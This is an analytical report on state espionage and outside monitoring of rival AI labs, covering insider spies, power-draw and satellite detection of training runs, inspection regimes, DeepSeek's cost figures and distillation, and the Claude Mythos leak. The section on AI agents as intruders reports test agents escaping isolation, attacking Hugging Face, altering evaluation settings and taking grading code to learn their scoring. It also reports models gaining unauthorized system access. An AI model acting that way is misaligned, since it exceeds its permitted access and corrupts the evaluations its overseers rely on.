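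The argument is right about headline results, which are small, widely useful inside a company and easy to memorize. It is much less convincing for a complete log that a spy updates every week. That access probably requires a long operation that only a state would fund, and the leading laboratories do not yet claim they can stop states.

### A former insider's estimate

Jacob Coxon researched pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of building dangerous systems irresponsibly. The following month he said on a podcast that China already had spies at both. Asked how sure he was, he answered "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

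Coxon offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the statement irresponsible, as UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports. The article also cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that suggest how many people could come under suspicion: 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, and 37% from the United States. Coxon declined to name anyone and said he did not want a witch hunt, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026). He also said he expected a ban on Chinese citizens at the companies, which would be sad because they were his friends.

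Someone could think it 90% likely that the two companies employ at least one spy and still think that almost every employee of any nationality is loyal. If the companies have 10,000 employees between them, and each has the same independent one-in-4,300 chance of being a spy, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign services had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, but he did not describe a case.

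Coxon's larger claim was that China could take American advances whenever it liked, so a lead was not worth much. That would require much more than having a spy inside a laboratory. The spy would need access to the right project and a way to get the material out, and engineers in China would then have to make use of it. A spy in the sales department could work there for years without seeing a model checkpoint.

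He proposed stricter vetting. He said the companies do no background checks on employees, though he admitted he was not an expert on security procedures. Vetting might stop some planted agents. It would do less to stop employees who joined in good faith and were later bribed or threatened by a foreign service. The laboratories would lose a large part of their best staff if they banned employees by nationality.

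### AI agents as intruders

RAND measures an attacker partly by how many skilled people it can put to work. AI agents may be changing what that means.

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

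No foreign state was involved, and the agents had a large advantage over an outside spy because they were already running inside OpenAI. But a spy who got in would want to reach some of the same places, since evaluation systems hold information about what a new model can do. The agents changed settings as well as reading files, so anyone secretly watching OpenAI's test results at that moment could have copied numbers that the company's own software had already altered.

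States have also begun to use AI agents. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them, according to Just Security. Beijing denied involvement, The Express Tribune reported. In a later report on cases up to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that the main danger is AI helping attackers work faster at every stage of an operation, against more targets and with fewer resources, rather than just finding new software flaws.

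If that is right, a group with ten skilled members may soon be able to run an operation that would once have needed 100, and a defense built for level 3 will stop fewer groups than its designers intended. Agents would be especially helpful for spying on metrics, which involves checking the same systems repeatedly and picking out the few messages that matter. But they make mistakes and leave traces, and defenders can use agents too.

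Automation could make an intruder's purpose even harder to establish. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the internet. A laboratory that finds an agent in its training cluster may now have to determine whether it came from a rival state, another company's failed test or the laboratory itself. A government that wrongly assumed a rival state was responsible could retaliate for an accident.

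### American collection and Chinese precautions

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls on the intelligence agencies and several other bodies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security, but does not specify how. No American agency is publicly known to have infiltrated a Chinese AI laboratory. However, an agency that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a laboratory that discovered the infiltration might have to keep quiet too.

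A documented precedent comes from the telecommunications industry. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and it hoped to use the company's equipment to spy on customers in other countries. Huawei now also makes AI chips, so it would be an even more interesting target today.

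American officials have long distinguished this sort of spying from China's. A 2014 directive by President Obama allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Under that rule, an agency could read a Chinese laboratory's test scores to warn the president, but could not pass its training methods to OpenAI to help the company compete. The Chinese laboratory would be unable to tell which purpose the spying served, so China would have to rely on Washington's assurances.

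Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can examine those without stealing anything. An American spy in China would instead want training logs for the models that developers are holding back, even though Chinese models usually trail American ones.

China has made accusations of its own. In December 2024 CNCERT, its national cyberattack response center, accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese organizations, one researching advanced materials and the other working on smart energy and digital information. The center named neither, and nothing public identifies them as AI laboratories. The following month DeepSeek restricted new sign-ups because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, and Chinese state media said the traffic came from US addresses. Those addresses are poor evidence of who was responsible, since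 attackers anywhere can use American servers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged hidden access in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

The precautions are better documented than the attacks. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Chinese officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, or that American authorities might detain them to gain leverage over Beijing. Those who did go had to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities when they returned. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer,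 was holding passports.

These limits target what people know and would not stop an intruder on a network. They may also make each government depend more on its spies. Researchers who meet at conferences learn roughly what others are working on and how well it is going, without anyone stealing a file. If they stop meeting, governments lose that source and can't easily check their spies' reports by asking researchers.

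Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that the United States and China agreed during a state visit by Xi Jinping to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. They could use it to discuss a break-in at a laboratory, but the conversation would be awkward. The government that found the intruder would want to know whether a training run had been altered or only read, and the other government could reassure it only by admitting that it had been spying.

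## Detecting training from outside through power use and imagery

A state can learn something about a rival's training run without entering its network. A large run uses as much electricity as a small city, produces heat that the operator has to remove, and takes place in buildings that satellites can photograph. This evidence can show where a run may be taking place, roughly how large it could be, and perhaps when it starts and stops. It does not include loss or test scores.

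### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a training run, the chips divide up the work of calculating how the weights should change. They then pause to exchange and combine their results before the next step, so the whole cluster computes and pauses almost in unison. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth out the resulting power swings, reports that an Nvidia H100 chip's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the exchange starts. The cycle repeats about once a second.

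Power use also fluctuates when a model is answering users' questions, but without the steady frequency of training. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds and removes them at every step.

Training on tens of thousands of chips causes swings in power use large enough to worry grid engineers. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) used models of two North American grids to study how these swings could set off wide-area oscillations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, has raised the same concern, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

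### One chip and one simulated data center

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether power use reveals training. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it trained and ran 17 open language models and handled 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step.

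This experiment used a single chip, so it did not measure the rhythm that chips in a cluster share because they wait for one another. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in the simulated power supply of a whole data center. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so they used a sonar method that tracks a drifting signal. It detected at least 96% of unconcealed runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler search for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

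These results are far from a working spy tool. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, because companies keep them private. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on this inference model. Neither study tested reinforcement learning. When an AI model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, its power use may resemble inference more than training, so the method could miss much of post-training.

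The sensor also has to be on or near the site. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe goes around a chip's cables. The simulated meter sits on the data center's supply and must take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter, which records a total every 15 minutes, would be too slow. A foreign service would need someone to install a suitable sensor, or access to one already there, which again means a break-in or a recruited employee.

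An operator can partly disguise training, though the disguises in both studies generally slowed it down or made it less efficient. The rhythm in power use can also disappear for innocent reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that evens out power use to protect the grid and equipment, and that removed the rhythm completely on a large training cluster. An analyst who did not know about the software might report that the run had stopped.

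### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. If the windows are independent, a data center that does no training at all will produce

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

or about three false alarms a day. A state watching 50 such sites would get 144.

Analysts can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Training continues for weeks, and a detector that caught 96% of training windows would go off about 276 times a day during training. If analysts ignored a site until it produced ten alarms in one day, a site with no training would be flagged less than once in 1,000 days. Kimpson and colleagues combined windows more flexibly and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

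Observing for longer does not help if all the false alarms have the same cause. A large batch of inference that repeats about once a second could set off the detector all day, and with every window the analysts would become more confident that they were seeing training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of such signals for each facility, but making one requires access to the site's equipment.

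Rivals often already know that a big AI data center trains models, so detecting training there would add little. The timing of a run would be more useful. If a steady pattern of power use stopped after three months, the run might have finished, and a new model might be coming soon. But the company might also have moved the work elsewhere, paused to fix a fault or switched the chips to inference.

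### How much compute a site can supply

Total power is easier to measure than rhythm, and it gives a rough idea of how large a run could be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts (MW). Each chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Suppose the cluster runs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of that maximum, close to what the Olmo 3 team achieved. It would then perform

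100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and three fifths of its estimate for Grok 4.

An outsider has to guess at much of this calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now seem to use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the maximum speed of an H100. At that speed, the cluster could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which is the upper limit for a run of that length using only those chips. The actual run could easily have been much smaller, because a company may divide its chips between a main run, experiments and paying customers. A company can also spread one run over several sites, and the whole run can then exceed the limit for any single site.

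A site's energy use is only loosely related to how much computation it does, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity may have done quite different amounts. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that one operation in the same 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending partly on the numbers being multiplied.

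A state could not judge a model's quality from even a perfect estimate of its training compute. A failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one. If better methods still halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did on average from 2012 to 2023, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could match one from 16 months earlier that used four times as much. A state that tracked only electricity would miss that improvement.

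### Satellites, grid records and people

A state without a meter on the site can estimate power use from satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centers have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. It uses this to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

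Epoch AI believes that its estimates of computing power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That would put the cluster above between 93 and 182 MW, which corresponds to between 2.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the other assumptions unchanged. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

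Images also rarely show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the whole site's computing power as equal to that of 199,000 H100s, but lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. A rival state could count the chips correctly and still attribute them to the wrong project.

Satellite images show construction better than activity, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so they can be used to check companies' claims about building progress. In April 2025 the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel did not appear close to completion until August. A government that believed the announcement would have overestimated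 progress by several months.

Some satellites can detect activity too. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to track rising emissions from a gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with about 770,000 AI chips. The instrument covers the contiguous United States every hour. The method suits a site with its own gas plant but would be much harder to use where a data center shares power stations with a city.

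Small sites are the main gap in detection from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the only source for this threshold, concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of maximum speed for 90 days, 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The largest new runs should be much harder to hide because they would need enormous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that by about 2027 the biggest could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s.

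Electricity records can point analysts to a site, but a foreign state can get them only with the utility's cooperation or by theft. The records can also mislead, because cryptocurrency mines use large amounts of power around the clock too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. Sensors outside the site can pick up some effects. heise online's *AI energy hunger* describes a study using about 770,000 sensors in American homes, which found that more than half of the homes with the most distorted power were within 20 miles of a major data center. The study did not distinguish training from other work, and proximity does not prove that a data center caused the distortion.

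People may know things that images and power data don't show. A technician may know which company rents a building, and an engineer may know whether its chips are training a new model. Scher (2026) judges in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret AI projects. Informants can be mistaken or lie, so an agency would want to compare their reports with images and power data.

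### Inspection by agreement

Two governments could also get many of these facts by agreeing to let each other check them. Each would declare its large data centers and their uses, and inspectors would count the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such declarations: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

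Cooperation would make a power meter much more informative. With only a meter and a confirmed number format, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the A100's capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work on their own chips, and several other conditions held, the figure would fall to about 6%. One condition is that inspectors know the chips' clock speed, which no method now in use can reliably check. Another is that any hidden work resembles the two examples the researchers measured.

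Agreed inspection should also cause less suspicion than an intrusion, whose purpose is hard to establish. The developer knows who installed an agreed meter and why, and a meter that both governments have examined can't change the weights. Arms control offers precedents. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to use its own monitoring systems, such as satellites, and forbade the other to interfere with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none ever has.

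These methods can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals. A slow meter at the edge of a site should reveal much less than a fast probe on a chip, but it also provides weaker evidence. Rerunning declared work would expose code and data unless both sides trusted the computers involved, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors would also learn the layout of the building and its power supply, which would help a saboteur.

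Inspections would put more secrets at risk in the country that is ahead, because its laboratories have more methods worth stealing. American companies could reasonably object that inspections would help China catch up. That objection is weaker if Dario Amodei is right to assume that foreign intelligence services already have sensitive information from these companies. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the checks to very large computing projects and using technology that shows whether a rule was followed without revealing the underlying data. Much of that technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with physical access could often take its place, but governments would have to let a rival's experts into some of their most sensitive buildings.

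Inspections would require much more of the United States and China than their agreed channel for discussing AI incidents. Even under a full inspection agreement, both governments would still have reasons to spy. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so each government would keep looking for hidden ones. Chip counts also do not show what a new model can do. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test a rival's model inside a protected computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

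## How DeepSeek's published training cost was misread in 2025

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published some of the figures that a rival's spies would want about its new model, V3: the number of chips used to train it, how long they ran, and what it would cost to rent that much chip time. Outside estimates suggest that the figures were about right. A month later, many Americans mistook the rental cost for the full cost of catching up with the United States.

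### The sum and its exclusions

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this breakdown:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
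| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens at 3.7 days per trillion, or about 54 days in all.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, and if the chips cost $25,000 each, buying 2,048 of them would have taken about $51 million. DeepSeek also states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it was helping. If those experiments used ten times as much chip time as the final run, the chip time for both would cost about $61 million. That figure would still exclude salaries and the training of DeepSeek's R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training.

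Some people doubted the published numbers, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes, but they pass a simple check. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pre-training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Spread over the reported chip-hours, that is about a third of an H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable. An analyst who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 18 times as much compute, and a speed that no H800 could reach.

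*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's figure. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time. The chip-hour figure was therefore more reliable than the dollar figure people remembered.

### How it became the cost of matching America

The alarm began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that R1 appeared to compete with OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. That figure was the rounded cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek had built R1 on, and did not include the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

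People then compared the $6 million with the billions that American laboratories were investing. One billion dollars is 179 times DeepSeek's total, but the laboratories' spending also covered research, failed runs, chips and several generations of models. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours and performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. At $2 an hour, that is $62 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure. Llama was five months older, but training methods usually improve by a factor of only about 1.5 in that time, so DeepSeek's engineers had done something impressive, though they had not made frontier AI a hundred times cheaper.

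Technology stocks fell on January 27. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* links the fall to the low reported cost of DeepSeek's model, which made investors worry that other AI companies were overvalued. Large American technology companies briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Many commentators called R1's release a Sputnik moment, after the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that convinced many Americans they had fallen behind.

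Just Security describes "a mixture of alarm and confusion" in American policy circles. There is much less public evidence that the news surprised the intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief interviewed former senior NSA and CIA officials for *China's DeepSeek breakthrough and what it means for national security*. One of them, Jennifer Ewbank, said she first thought of data privacy and possible espionage, which are dangers to people who use a Chinese model. Because these officials had left government, their views are a poor guide to what serving analysts had expected. DeepSeek's figures had been public for a month, so if those analysts were surprised, lack of access was not the reason.

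### Opposite lessons

Some people concluded that export controls on chips had failed and that the United States could stay ahead only by moving faster. Others thought the United States should tighten the controls. An earlier statement by DeepSeek's chief executive was evidence for the second view. He said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which quotes him, concludes that even the most effective controls can't completely stop models from improving.

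The published cost could not settle this argument because the two sides were partly asking different questions. If everyone adopts a method that makes training 11 times as efficient, a country with few chips can reach a level of ability that used to be out of its reach, so the controls become weaker at keeping it below that level. But a rival with 16 times as much computing power keeps that advantage and can use the method to build something better. DeepSeek had published many of its methods, so American companies could use them to build better models.

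Washington later prioritized speed and loosened some chip controls, though neither decision followed from DeepSeek's cost figure alone. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In January 2026 the Trump administration began deciding case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to commercial buyers in China, instead of presuming it would refuse.

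### The data that DeepSeek did not price

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors to distill theirs. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

More details came out in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect model outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Just Security also cites a senior American official who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips,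 though that model came after V3.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They call the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of this distillation.

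The agencies do not estimate that true cost. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they rely on DeepSeek's own report and offer no independent accounts. The outputs themselves may have cost little. Ten billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published total. The omission is large only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without the American models, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of that.

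The advisory also lists models that were released too late to have contributed to the run DeepSeek described in December 2024. Among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, the agencies include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. If so, that part of the list is evidence about DeepSeek's conduct but not about the $5.6 million figure.

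Distillation and good engineering could both have contributed. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set out to develop new model designs because advanced chips were scarce in China. Just Security concedes that outsiders struggle to measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

This uncertainty makes it harder to judge a rival's future progress. A company that depends heavily on the outputs of American models may follow closely behind the leaders but struggle to pass them, while one with better methods of its own might overtake them. V3's training log would not necessarily have shown which kind of company DeepSeek was, because a log can record trillions of training tokens without recording where they came from.

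The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this is weaker than accusing Beijing of ordering them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

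### Measuring a rival by its released models

Governments can avoid some of these problems by ignoring what a model cost and testing what it can do. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

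p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looks for the time when American models had the same ability as the Chinese one.

On CAISI's (2026) ability scale, DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked comparable to American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

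DeepSeek's choice of tests made a difference of six months, far more than statistical error did. If the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, CAISI's 28-point margin of error for V4 equals about two weeks of progress.

Other estimates vary with what is being compared. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.AI's GLM 5.3, close to Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. Epoch AI has also found an average gap of four months since January 2026 between the best models from any country with published weights and the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute was referring to models including V4 Pro, so two allied governments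 gave different lags for the same model.

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the difference in score. In July 2026 it put China's shortfall at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports. The direction of the trend is disputed. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away, while a chart by Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

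Tests of released models miss whatever developers are holding back, and they give a government no warning, because everyone else can use the model by the time the government can test it. But developers can't fake the results as easily as a score in a log, because the testers run the model themselves.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. This time the alarm was mainly about performance. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. DW described Kimi K3 as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets.

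Much of the excitement came from one ranking, in which people compare the websites and other interfaces that models build. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 came first with 1,679 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 1,631. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%. In the British and American governments' tests of exploiting software flaws, it scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% at the American frontier.

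In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. He noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. An analyst could therefore have predicted a model about this good by extending the trend.

People began repeating the policy arguments of 2025 almost immediately. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States must not slow development with excessive regulation. Mowshowitz complained that every strong Chinese model leads some people to argue for selling China more chips and others to demand that American companies take fewer precautions. He thinks many of them want another DeepSeek moment because it would support what they already believe.

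Distillation came up again in the September advisory, which accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so public access to it could have helped only with the last stages of training. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly explains some of Kimi K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, and that the model's size accounts for many.

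Government testers had published their results within days, but better measurements seem to have done little to calm the wider debate. In December 2026 Qian wrote that many people were "still living in the DeepSeek shock". They accepted that China was behind on tests but worried that it had some hidden advantage in talent, electricity or data. Several people Qian met on a visit to Washington said that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody could say how big the lead had to be.

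### What American agencies should collect

The AI Action Plan recommends, but does not order, action to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". The recommendation appears under the heading of AI adoption. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, mentions only assessing the implications of such projects, but the plan's own wording includes collecting intelligence on them.

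The plan would have the intelligence agencies work with the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and CAISI. CAISI could be especially useful for interpreting stolen test scores. It already tests Chinese models when they come out, so its staff could compare a stolen score with the finished model's performance and learn how far to trust later stolen scores.

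## The 2026 leak about Claude Mythos and the reaction in Beijing

In March 2026, anyone who knew where to look could read files showing what Anthropic planned to say about Claude Mythos, its most powerful model, which was still unannounced. There is no public evidence that a foreign government found the files, but this is the closest known case to a rival reading a laboratory's own view of an unreleased model. By August, officials in Beijing were reportedly anxious about Mythos, though the leak explains little of their anxiety.

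### A draft in an open store

Anthropic kept its website material, published and unpublished, in a central store that anyone could query without a login. The Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that every file in the store was public unless someone marked it private, and that Anthropic seems to have forgotten to do this for some sensitive files. A Cambridge security researcher who reviewed the store for Fortune counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic closed access on March 26, after Fortune told it about the problem. RAND's security levels had little bearing on this mistake because the draft was in a publishing tool.

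Most of the files were images, banners and logos left over from old blog posts. One document described a private retreat where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features. Another was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the draft, training was complete and Mythos belonged to a new tier above Opus, the company's largest models until then. The draft claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also described Mythos as far ahead of every other AI model in cyber capabilities, and said Anthropic would therefore offer it first to organizations that could use it to strengthen their defenses. When Fortune asked about the model, a spokesperson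 confirmed that it existed and called it a "step change."

Fortune's account of the draft mentions no loss curve, compute figure or test score. An analyst would have learned that a strong model existed and how Anthropic planned to release it, but not how strong it was, since "dramatically higher" could mean 10 percentage points or 40. Anthropic had also written the draft for the public, which makes it weaker evidence than a private message between two engineers would have been. The warnings about cyberattacks advertise how powerful the model is, even though they may look like an admission against the company's interest.

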